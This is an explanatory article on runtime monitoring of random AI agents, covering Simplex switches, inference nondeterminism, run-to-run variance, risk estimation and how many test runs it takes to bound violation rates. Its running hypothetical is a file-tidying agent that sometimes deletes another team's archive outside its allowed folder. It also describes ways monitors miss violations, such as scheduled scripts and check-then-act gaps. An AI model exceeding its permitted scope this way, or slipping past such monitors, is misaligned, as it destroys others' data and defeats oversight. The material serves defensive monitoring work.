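# Runtime monitoring of AI agents whose outputs are random

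## What does a runtime monitor do, and where does randomness enter?

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another system as it runs and issues a verdict or raises an alarm. Some monitors can also stop the system or hand control to something safer. The research field that studies such monitors is called runtime verification. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) contrasts it with the older goal of proving a system correct before it runs. Such a proof needs a complete and accurate model of the system and its surroundings. Nobody has one for a neural network operating in an open environment, but a monitor can work from the system's actual behaviour instead.

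The monitored system may be an agent, which is a language model that uses tools over many steps to run commands, edit files, or click through web pages. It may also be a controller, which is a program (often a neural network) that steers a physical system such as an aircraft. Either can behave differently on two occasions that look the same from outside, so watching the first gives a monitor only limited evidence about the second.

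### The monitoring loop

Suppose a company gives an agent the job of tidying a shared file store. The agent may list, read, move and delete files in one folder, but it must not delete files outside that folder. The folder contains a link to another team's archive. In most attempts the agent leaves the link alone, but occasionally it follows the link, mistakes the archive for clutter and deletes its files.

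A monitor for this agent repeats four operations: observe, score, compare and act. Before each command runs, the monitor reads the command and any record it has of earlier ones, then turns that evidence into a number. The number could be a count of the outside files the command would remove, or a second language model's estimate of the probability, between 0 and 1, that the agent is about to break the rule. The monitor compares the number with a switching threshold, say 0.3. If the number is below the threshold, the command runs. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the fallback, a safer behaviour, which here could mean halting the agent and asking a person.

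A few definitions make this precise. The agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses its next action: given the history $h_t$ of everything up to step $t$, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action. A *run* $\tau$ is one complete sequence of states, actions and observations. A *violation* is an event that the safety rule forbids, here the deletion of an outside file. The *violation probability* comes in two versions, one for the whole run and one for what remains of it:

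$$p = \Pr(\tau \text{ contains a violation}), \qquad p_t = \Pr(\text{a violation occurs after step } t \mid h_t).$$

Suppose the agent opens the link and lists the archive in 6 runs out of 100, and empties the archive in half of those. Then $p$ is 0.03. Once the agent has listed the archive, $p_t$ rises to 0.5, and if the agent then moves on to other work, $p_t$ falls to nearly zero. The monitor can't observe these probabilities directly, so it has to estimate them. It can err by raising a false alarm on a safe run or by a missed detection on an unsafe one.

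### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a standard arrangement in control engineering for the "act" part of the loop. It consists of an untrusted main controller, a trusted fallback controller and a switch between them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. An engineer has a slow sorting routine that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. A verified wrapper lets the fast routine rearrange the items but not add, alter or drop any. The wrapper also times the routine and checks that its output is in order. If the fast routine finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the output is correct no matter what replaces the fast routine, even a person sorting by hand.

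It may be impossible to check whether a command to a physical system is "correct", so Sha's switch checks whether the state after the command would still lie in the region where the simple controller keeps the system stable. If it might not, the switch rejects the command. Otherwise it accepts the command without proof that it is correct. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its main flight software is new and complicated, its secondary controller is based on the 747's control laws, and the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle. According to Mehmood et al. (2021), the trusted computing base in the traditional design includes the simple controller and the switch but not the main controller.

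The switch needs a measure of how close the system is to breaking a safety rule. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use a function $\varphi(x)$ of the state $x$ that must never fall below zero. This function is a *safety margin*, and it becomes negative when the system breaks the rule. The margin of a whole run is the smallest value $\varphi$ takes during the run.

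For a car heading towards a wall, $\varphi$ is the distance $d$ to the wall, and a switch that waits for $d$ to become small will often act too late. Choose units in which full braking takes off one unit of speed per unit of time. A car at speed $v$ then needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop, and the quantity to watch is

$$h = 2d - v^2.$$

At a distance of 8, a car at speed 3 has $h = 7$ and plenty of room. At speed 4, $h$ is 0 and the brakes have to go on now. At speed 5, $h$ is −9: the car has not touched anything yet, and it is going to. A Simplex switch therefore hands over to the fallback as soon as $h$ drops below some small positive buffer $\varepsilon$. (How large the buffer should be when $h$ itself is uncertain is a harder question, which belongs with switching rules.)

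The file agent's margin is much cruder. It might be +1 as long as every deleted file was inside the folder, and $-n$ once the agent has deleted $n$ files outside it. The margin doesn't shrink as the agent approaches the link, so any early warning has to come from an estimate of risk.

Hobbs and colleagues' main example of a working system is Auto GCAS, which protects F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The untrusted main controller is the pilot. The monitor forecasts the path the aircraft would take during a fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a hard pull-up, and triggers the manoeuvre when that path meets the terrain plus a buffer. In May 2016 it saved a student who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and was diving from over 17,000 feet. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". One pilot had told researchers that a single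 needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

In principle, the guarantee holds even if the main controller is random. Hobbs and colleagues stress that it holds for any main controller, provided that the switch identifies exactly which states are recoverable and the fallback works. But the guarantee depends on a model of the system, and it no longer holds when the real system differs too much from the model. With language-model agents, the recoverable states are also often unknown. Randomness starts to matter when the monitor has to predict what an action will do instead of computing it. For example, a check on file paths will stop a plain delete command, but it will not stop a script that the agent writes now and a scheduler runs tonight, unless the monitor can predict what the script will do.

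### Where the randomness comes from

It can enter through the sampling of tokens, the system that serves the model, the environment, or the monitor itself.

Sampling is the familiar one. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

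The temperature $T$ sets how likely the draw is to pick lower-scoring tokens. At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token. Above zero, the draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so fixing the generator's seed repeats the draw. Fixing the seed does not remove numerical differences in how a server computes the scores, a distinction that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) emphasizes.

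Because of those differences, the same prompt can still get two different answers at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, traces the cause step by step, starting with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

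A language model's kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor) add numbers in a fixed order for an input of a given shape. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same data, gave exactly the same bits every time. The popular explanation for why the order changes, that the processor's cores run in parallel and whichever finishes first goes first, is therefore mostly wrong for language models.

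A server groups requests from many users into one batch, and its kernels split up their additions differently depending on the batch size. A kernel is *batch-invariant* if it gives each request the same result at every batch size, and the standard kernels are not. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control, so the answer to any one user can vary by chance even when every component is deterministic. The discrepancy is usually in the last digits of the token scores and doesn't affect the output. But when two tokens nearly tie, it can reverse their ranking, which then affects everything the model writes afterwards.

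Thinking Machines Lab tested how often this happens by asking the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. There were 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

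Batch-invariant software fixes this problem but runs more slowly. In a speed test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds after some tuning, compared with 26 for the standard software. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch required determinism, throughput for the entire batch fell by 56%. It suggests that this may be why deterministic serving is still largely limited to debugging. *CoRun* (2026) aims to reduce the slowdown by padding batches to a fixed size so that their shape stays constant.

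*Vosti* (2026) points out that, besides batch size, the scheduler and the cache affect which tokens the kernels process together, and invariant kernels cannot compensate for an engine that supplies different input. To isolate the effect of the cache, *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time. When a server reuses stored work on the beginning of a prompt, it computes fewer tokens in one pass, which also changes the arithmetic. The paper also cites a measurement in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. Anyone who monitors an agent through a commercial service can therefore assume only that temperature zero makes its outputs less random.

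The environment is another source of randomness. The file store has other users, and one of them may save a document after the agent lists a folder but before it sends the delete command. Timing alone can also change what the agent sees. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a desktop computer. The usual software takes two to three seconds from an action to the next screenshot. The paper's faster version takes 2 to 28 milliseconds, so a screenshot can arrive before the screen has finished updating. In one pair of screenshots, taken 5.8 seconds apart with no action in between, the "Save As" window appears only in the second.

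Finally, a monitor that gets its score from a language model is subject to the same randomness from sampling and serving, so it may give different verdicts on identical evidence. A monitor that resolves file paths with ordinary code does not have this problem. The agent's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate multiply. If the agent empties the archive in 3 runs out of 100 and the monitor catches nine such runs in ten, then 3 runs in 1,000 lose the archive without an alarm. Replaying one recorded run to the monitor many times shows only the monitor's randomness, so measuring the agent's randomness requires running the agent again.

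### How much whole runs differ

The effects of one stray token tend to spread through an agent's run, because whatever the model writes becomes part of what it reads at the next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the resulting variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where automated tests check the repair. They paired three models with two scaffolds (the software around a model that runs its tool calls and feeds back the results), tried two temperature settings for each pair, and ran every combination ten times on the full benchmark, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of issues solved in a single pass over the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the worst pass and the best. Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation, and for the model Qwen3-32B in one scaffold the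 standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

Runs diverged early. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of temperature-0 runs on an issue in the web framework Django, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning before one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

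A spread of a few points in the total can come with much larger variation in individual tasks, because a total over 500 tasks averages away most of the chance. If every task were a fair coin toss, the standard deviation of the total would be only about 2.2 points. DeepSWE-preview in its own training scaffold solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. *ComponentBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, although 17.3% of the tasks changed their outcome, with equal numbers of gains and losses. A monitor faces one run of one task, so the task-level figures are the relevant ones.

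Three evaluations ran each task five times, so their results allow that count. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1 on coding scenarios, choosing it because it was strong enough to finish many of them but inconsistent enough to show the variance. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) re-ran a Sonnet agent on 87 benchmark tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, on 50 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark in two setups, one with the usual screenshots and one with the fast ones.

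| Evaluation | Passed all five times | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sonnet | 12 | 12 | 63 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, usual screenshots | 42 | 2 | 6 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, fast screenshots | 40 | 5 | 5 |

On these tasks, one run is a good guide to the next for GPT-6 Astra but not for GLM-5.1, whose results varied between runs in half of the scenarios. Model strength probably explains part of the difference. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models diagnose faults in three passes. The stronger model, Sol, solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the cases at least once than the weaker model, Luna, but the share solved in some passes and not others was 7–8% for Sol, compared with 32–36% for Luna. Weaker models can be consistent too. In *HEPToolBench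 1.2* (2026), a test on particle physics software, ten locally served models got the same pass or fail result in all five runs for 231 of 280 combinations of model and task.

On long, difficult tasks, by contrast, results can vary widely between attempts. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office jobs that span several business applications and mostly take more than 100 steps. On one personnel case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 of the available credit in three attempts. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro failed in much the same way every time, scoring 0.10. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and the average effect is smaller: taking the best of three attempts instead of a single one raised scores by about 8 points. The environment may also contribute to the variation. Shi and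 colleagues rule it out because every attempt began from an identical reset state, but a reset doesn't control timing, and the missing "Save As" window shows that timing can affect the result.

A monitor can ignore some differences between runs. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose comparing only the properties that later processing uses. If $g$ picks out those properties, two results $y$ and $y'$ are equivalent when $g(y) = g(y')$. For example, GPT-6 Astra cleaned up a column of film titles five times, in 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. It got full credit each time, so the runs are equivalent when judged by the finished spreadsheet.

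For the file agent, $g$ would be the list of files the agent deleted outside its folder. Two runs that sort the folder differently but delete nothing outside it are then equivalent, even if their commands have little in common. A benchmark's pass mark, like all the figures above, instead measures whether the agent finished the job. If an agent tidied its folder perfectly in fifty runs but emptied the archive in one of them, a checker that inspects only the folder would record fifty passes.

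## What can a monitor conclude from watching one run?

A monitor watching one run can often tell whether the run has broken the rule so far, however random the agent is. It can usually give only a probability that the rest of the run will break it. Watching one run also reveals very little about how often the policy breaks the rule, because that rate is a property of the whole distribution of runs. For example, an agent can leave the archive alone in one run and empty it in the next.

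### What has already happened

Monitors in runtime verification traditionally issue one of three verdicts after each step. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines the verdict as "yes" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the rule, "no" if every continuation breaks it, and "unknown" otherwise. Later observations cannot change a "yes" or "no" verdict.

For the rule that the file agent must never delete a file outside its folder, the verdict is "unknown" until the first outside deletion and "no" from then on. That verdict is the same whether the agent had a 3% or a 0.003% chance of making the deletion. The monitor can't return "yes" while the agent is running with permission to delete, because the agent could still delete an outside file. Once the run ends, a monitor that has seen every deletion can return "yes" with certainty if none was outside the folder.

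The monitor has to see the events that the rule is about. Bollig compares systems with errors that the monitor can't observe directly. If a visible signal always follows two steps later, the monitor will catch every error. If the system looks the same afterwards, the monitor will never catch any. If the signal always comes eventually but with no limit on the delay, the monitor will catch every error but may take arbitrarily long to do so. A log of the agent's own commands doesn't record what the script does when a scheduler runs it tonight, so the log may show no outside deletions even after the script has emptied the archive.

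### Checking an action before it executes

A monitor can have the same certainty one moment earlier, when the agent has chosen an action but the software hasn't executed it yet. Let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the policy picks action $a$ after history $h$. The probability that a forbidden action gets through the check is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the check permits } a]\cdot \mathbf{1}[a \text{ breaks the rule}],$$

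where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. If the check never permits an action that breaks the rule, every term is zero, whatever the policy's probabilities are.

This only works if nothing relevant changes between the check and the action. Security researchers call that gap *time-of-check to time-of-use*, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents that read something in one step and act on it in the next. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen infrastructure operations, such as deleting a stored file or granting someone a role, on a real database while a second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. When the software checked the conditions first and wrote afterwards, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. Making the condition part of the write itself eliminated unsafe writes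 in all 3,520 trials.

The success covered only the hazards that the condition described. Zheng and colleagues also tried five that it left out, and all five got through. They found a subtler failure in a check that compares version numbers to see whether a record has changed since the agent read it. No unsafe writes got through when the software remembered the number, but 4.9% of decisions led to one when the check relied on the number in the model's proposal. The rate was 14.7% for Phi-4-mini, a small model that gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. The check is therefore immune to the policy's randomness only if it takes nothing from the policy except the action under review.

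An action can also have effects that don't appear in its text. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent approved to mark an invoice as paid. The agent runs exactly the approved command, but a database trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Their program, EffectMatch, runs the command in a transaction that it can still undo, lists the changes, and compares them with the approval. It commits the changes if they match and rolls them back if they don't. If it can't establish that it has seen every change, it treats the outcome as indeterminate and stops any work that depends on that outcome. In tests on 206 public business tasks, it let every clean execution through and stopped every incorrect one. A payment sent to an outside bank is harder to handle this way because it can't be rolled back.

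### What happens next

We can see why the future is different by working through a small *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Suppose the file agent moves between states as follows, and a run stops once it reaches "deleted" or "finished".

| Current state | Tidying next | In archive next | Deleted next | Finished next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
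| Tidying | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.47 |
| In archive | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Let $v_A$ be the probability of an eventual deletion from the archive state and $v_T$ the same probability from the tidying state. Each is an average over the possible next states:

$$v_A = 0.20 + 0.60\,v_A \;\Rightarrow\; v_A = 0.5, \qquad v_T = 0.50\,v_T + 0.03\,v_A \;\Rightarrow\; v_T = 0.03.$$

Even with this table and a full view of the agent, a monitor's risk estimate for an agent in the archive is still 0.5, because half of the runs with exactly this history go on to delete the archive. Which runs do so depends on random draws that haven't happened yet, so no monitor could tell them apart at this point. A monitor could be certain of the outcome only in a state where the probability of deletion is 0 or 1, or if it intervenes.

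Many monitors look only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps. From the archive, this is 0.20 for one step, $0.20 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.32$ for two, and 0.39 for three. With a switching threshold of 0.3, a monitor that looks two steps ahead stops the agent, but one that looks only one step ahead does not.

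Now suppose the log leaves out file paths, so that the monitor can't tell tidying from being in the archive. The system is then a *hidden Markov chain*, in which the states follow a Markov chain but the monitor sees only an output that may be the same in several states. It has to weight each state by its probability given the outputs so far. After one step, an agent that is still running is in the archive with probability $0.03/(0.50+0.03)$, or about 0.06. This probability rises to 0.31 after five steps and 0.61 after ten, because visits to the archive tend to last longer than tidying. Averaged over the two states, the risk of an eventual deletion is 0.06 after one step, 0.18 after five and 0.32 after ten. The risk therefore crosses the threshold at the tenth step, although the monitor has seen only that the agent is still running.

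According to Skurka and colleagues, this average is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error. If the probabilities in the table are known only roughly, they have the monitor assume the worst case. For example, if the 0.20 chance of deletion could be anything from 0.10 to 0.30, with the chance of "finished" changing to compensate, $v_A$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and the monitor uses 0.75. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) uses the same quantity to define a correct monitor, which should raise an alarm only when the risk, given the observations, exceeds an acceptable threshold.

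### Almost certain verdicts

A monitor watching a hidden Markov chain may become almost certain of a verdict without ever being able to prove it. *Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) gives an example in which the monitor must decide whether a "b" will ever appear. At its first step, the system moves with probability ½ to a state that prints "a" forever, and otherwise to a state that prints "a" or "b" at random. A single "b" answers the question, but half of all runs contain none, and no number of "a"s proves that a "b" won't come. Still, if the second state prints "b" half the time, it produces twenty "a"s in a row only about once in a million attempts. A monitor that sees twenty "a"s and concludes that no "b" will come will therefore hardly ever be wrong.

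Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, turn this into a general definition. Every run of a finite chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves. Label each of these sets good or bad. The chain is *monitorable* if, for every error level $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a monitor with

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{bad run}) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{good run}) \le \varepsilon.$$

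This is possible exactly when some long-run pattern of observations has probability 1 in bad runs and 0 in good ones. Given the chain, a computer can check this in polynomial time, although an earlier paper had wrongly claimed that no algorithm could. Grigore and Kiefer show that checking whether a monitor will almost surely reach a *certain* verdict is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably much harder. But if every output identifies the state, the answer is always yes.

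The monitor tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations in a good run divided by their probability in a bad run, and raises an alarm when the ratio falls to $\varepsilon$ or below. Any sequence that triggers the alarm is at most $\varepsilon$ times as probable in a good run as in a bad one. Adding up all such sequences gives a false-alarm probability of at most $\varepsilon$. If the chain is monitorable, a bad run sets off the alarm with probability 1, and the average number of observations this takes grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

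Monitorability means only that the monitor will eventually detect a bad run. The definition sets no limit on how late this happens, so it may come after the damage. For example, the file agent's chain is perfectly monitorable if deletions are visible, because a monitor can wait for a deletion and then raise the alarm. The method also requires the designer to know the chain.

### Rules with no deadline

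For some rules, a monitor limited to the three traditional verdicts can only ever return "unknown". One example is "the agent always eventually saves a backup", which has the general form "always eventually $p$", meaning that $p$ happens again and again without end. After any finite run, the agent could keep saving backups forever or never save another, so the run can't settle whether the rule holds. "Every request eventually gets an answer" has the same problem. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, cites a count in which a monitor could never give a definite verdict on 43 of 97 formulas from a collection of common software specifications.

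The practical remedy is to add a deadline. A finite run can break the rule "Every request gets an answer within ten steps." But this is a different rule from the original, and sometimes nobody knows the right deadline.

Another approach uses the system's randomness. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the monitor knows only that the chain is finite and that correct runs have positive probability. But the monitor can see the system's state, so it recognises when the system returns to an earlier one. It can also abort a run and start again. The paper's "cautious" monitor restarts as soon as the run has completed a loop that would break the rule if repeated forever. With probability 1, it restarts only finitely often, and the run after the last restart satisfies the rule.

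The cautious monitor can be very slow, though. If a system has to pass through $n$ states and pauses in each with probability ½, the monitor mistakes every pause for a permanent halt, so it needs at least $2^n$ steps on average. A bold monitor avoids most of the needless restarts by requiring more repetitions before it restarts the run, and it raises that number each time the run escapes from a loop. *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (Esparza and Grande, 2023) extends the approach to systems whose states are only partly visible. These monitors suit testing better than deployment, since restarting an agent doesn't restore the lost archive.

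Fischer instead gives a verdict on the run at hand, together with a measure of confidence. The monitor takes the states and transitions it has seen so far and treats them as the whole system, because that is the chain under which the observed run is most likely. In this chain, the run will stay forever in the last group of states it has been circling through, so it satisfies the rule with probability either 0 or 1. That decides the verdict. The confidence is a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observed run is under this chain than under any chain in which the verdict might be wrong. It is at least

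$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p_{\min}}\right)^{m},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the probability of any transition that the system can make, and $m$ is how often the run has left the least-visited state in the group.

Suppose an agent sends a request and then alternates between "waiting" and "retrying". After 20 rounds, the verdict on "every request eventually gets an answer" is "no". If $p_{\min}$ is 0.05, the confidence is $(1/0.95)^{20}$, or about 2.8. This is weak, because a server that answers 5% of retries would leave the agent without an answer for 20 rounds 36% of the time. Reaching a confidence of 100 takes 90 rounds, or 4,603 if $p_{\min}$ is 0.001. With no lower limit, the confidence never rises above 1, because the server might answer with some probability too small to notice.

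A confidence of 100 doesn't mean a 99% chance that the verdict is right, because that would require a prior probability for each possible chain. Fischer argues that such a prior makes little sense for systems that people design. The method also needs a finite chain with visible states, which is a bigger obstacle for language-model agents. An agent's next action can depend on everything in its context, which keeps growing, so strictly speaking the agent never returns to the same state and the verdict stays "unknown". A designer can group histories under labels such as "waiting", but the next step may then depend on more than the label, in which case the formula no longer holds exactly.

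### How often the policy breaks the rule

If a policy's violation probability is $p$, a single run is clean with probability $1-p$. That is 0.97 for the file agent and 0.9999 for an agent 300 times safer, so a clean run is only 1.03 times as likely from the safer agent. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean run rules out only violation probabilities above 95%, so any useful upper bound takes many runs. A run with a violation is more informative, since it proves that $p$ isn't zero and, at the same confidence level, rules out values below 5%.

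Watching the run more closely doesn't solve this. Suppose two versions of the agent differ only in that one opens the link in 6% of runs and the other in 12%. With enough runs, a monitor could tell them apart by counting how often each opens the link, but a single run shows only whether the agent opened it that time. Kiefer and Sistla explain that a monitor with many runs can distinguish any two hidden Markov chains whose observation probabilities differ at all, but that a monitor with one run often can't.

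Long runs that face the same choice over and over are an exception. Kiefer and Sistla describe two chains that print "a" with probabilities $½+\delta$ and $½-\delta$ at every step. A monitor can tell from one run which chain it is watching, after a number of observations proportional to $1/\delta^2$. This may apply to a controller that adjusts a valve every second for a month, but it doesn't apply to an agent that gets one or two chances to open a link.

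### Approvals and replays

Each time an agent generates something again, it makes a new draw from its policy. If a person approves a plan and the agent then generates the plan again before carrying it out, the approval was only for the first draw. Even at temperature zero, two separately generated answers to the question about Richard Feynman would match word for word less than 8% of the time. Many of those differences are harmless, but no one can tell from the approval which ones are.

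The remedy is to store the approved action instead of asking the agent for it again. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the exact tool call and its parameters while a person reviews it, then resumes from the stored copy. Zhang and colleagues go further and tie each approval to the current state of the task, one revision of the plan and a single execution. If someone approves a payment to a vendor and then blocklists the vendor, the approval lapses even though the agent's command hasn't changed.

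Replaying an incident has the same problem. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that running an agent again rarely reproduces the original run, because the model's output varies, the outside data has changed, and the number of retries may differ. If the file agent empties the archive in 3% of runs, there is a 54% chance that twenty new runs will all leave it intact. Failing to reproduce the deletion therefore gives an engineer little reason to doubt the report.

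According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a faithful replay requires the same code and starting state, deterministic software around the model, a record of every model response and outside input, and a check that each recorded response goes to the request it originally answered. Under full replay, *Chronicle* reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times without calling a model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model with a fixed seed, serving one request at a time, also replays exactly. For hosted models, it reports how often the replayed actions match the original ones.

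What counts as a match depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two ways of reconstructing failed runs and found a large difference under a strict comparison of the printed text. Most of that difference disappeared when the comparison used the final database and the task's own checker. Even when the databases match, they may leave out hidden state that a later program needs.

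To estimate how likely the deletion was, an engineer has to let the model choose again, and the deletion is easier to reproduce from some points in the run than from others. If the engineer restarts from the beginning of the task, there is an 86% chance that none of five live attempts will include the deletion. That chance falls to 3% if the engineer restarts just after the agent entered the archive, where the risk of deletion is 0.5.

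## How many runs does it take to bound the chance of a violation?

*Statistical model checking* estimates how often a policy breaks the rule and calculates the margin of error. A program generates random runs of the system, checks each one against the rule, and counts the violations. It then uses the count to estimate the violation probability or to test whether that probability is below a limit.

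In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons tested whether a probability meets a chosen threshold, using a method that factories use to accept or reject a batch of goods from a sample. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues estimated the probability itself in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (2004). Both methods need only a way to generate runs, and the number of runs doesn't depend on how many states the system has. Hérault and colleagues tried theirs on a standard puzzle in which philosophers around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. With 25 philosophers, the system has about $10^{24}$ states. PRISM, a program that computes the probability from the full set of states, ran out of memory at 30 philosophers. The sampling program took about 2.3 hours for 100 philosophers and never stored more than one run at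 a time. Nobody can list the states of a language-model agent, so sampling is often the only option.

### When every run is clean

Suppose the file agent tidies a test copy of the store $n$ times and never deletes an outside file. If the runs are independent, an agent with violation probability $p$ produces such a record with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show at 95% confidence that $p$ is under 1%, the tester needs enough runs that an agent at exactly 1% would get through all of them cleanly no more than 5% of the time:

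$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

It takes 299 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation is below 1%. For a small limit $p$, the number of runs is close to $3/p$, because $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956.

The file agent, with a violation probability of 3%, would pass the 299-run test about once in 9,000 attempts. But agents well under the limit also often fail the test. An agent with a violation probability of 0.5%, half the limit, fails 78% of the time, and even one at 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time.

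A tester who plans a longer test of 473 runs can accept one violation and still claim a probability under 1% at the same confidence. But the tester has to choose this plan before seeing the results. Suppose the tester starts with 299 runs, sees one violation, and only then decides to continue to 473. An agent with a violation probability of exactly 1% can now pass with either no violations in 299 runs or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

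### Estimating the probability

Sometimes the tester wants the probability itself. Let $\hat p$ be the share of $n$ independent runs that contained a violation. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this share can be far from the truth:

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the tester accepts a probability $\delta$ of being off by $\varepsilon$ or more, setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

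$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, so an error of 0.1 takes 185 runs and an error of 0.01 takes 18,445. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. Hérault and colleagues used a looser version of the inequality, which leads to $4\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ runs, eight times as many.

Even the tighter formula requires more runs than necessary when violations are expected to be rare. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every $p$, so its bound has to be wide enough for $p = \tfrac12$, where outcomes vary most. After 185 clean runs, it puts the violation probability between 0 and 10%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of violations. It includes every $p$ for which a count at least as high as the observed one and a count at least as low each have a probability of at least 2.5%. After the same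 185 clean runs, it goes from 0 to 2%. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate that an error of 0.01 takes at most 9,701 runs with Clopper-Pearson, and they advise against using Hoeffding's inequality for probabilities at all.

Some popular intervals are worse than wasteful. The usual textbook formula is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

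If there have been no violations, $\hat p$ and the width of the interval are both 0, so a single clean run would seem to show that the agent never breaks the rule. Budde and colleagues call a method *sound* if its intervals contain the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever that value is. They surveyed the default settings of existing tools. Of the ten that can keep sampling until they reach a given precision, only two used a method proven sound. A common procedure recomputes the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough, but a lucky streak can make the interval narrow too early.

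### Wald's sequential test

Often the tester only needs to know whether the probability of a violation is above or below a limit. Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* that a precise estimate is wasted effort if it turns out to be far from the limit. Younes and Simmons therefore used the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. With this test, the tester checks after every run whether to stop.

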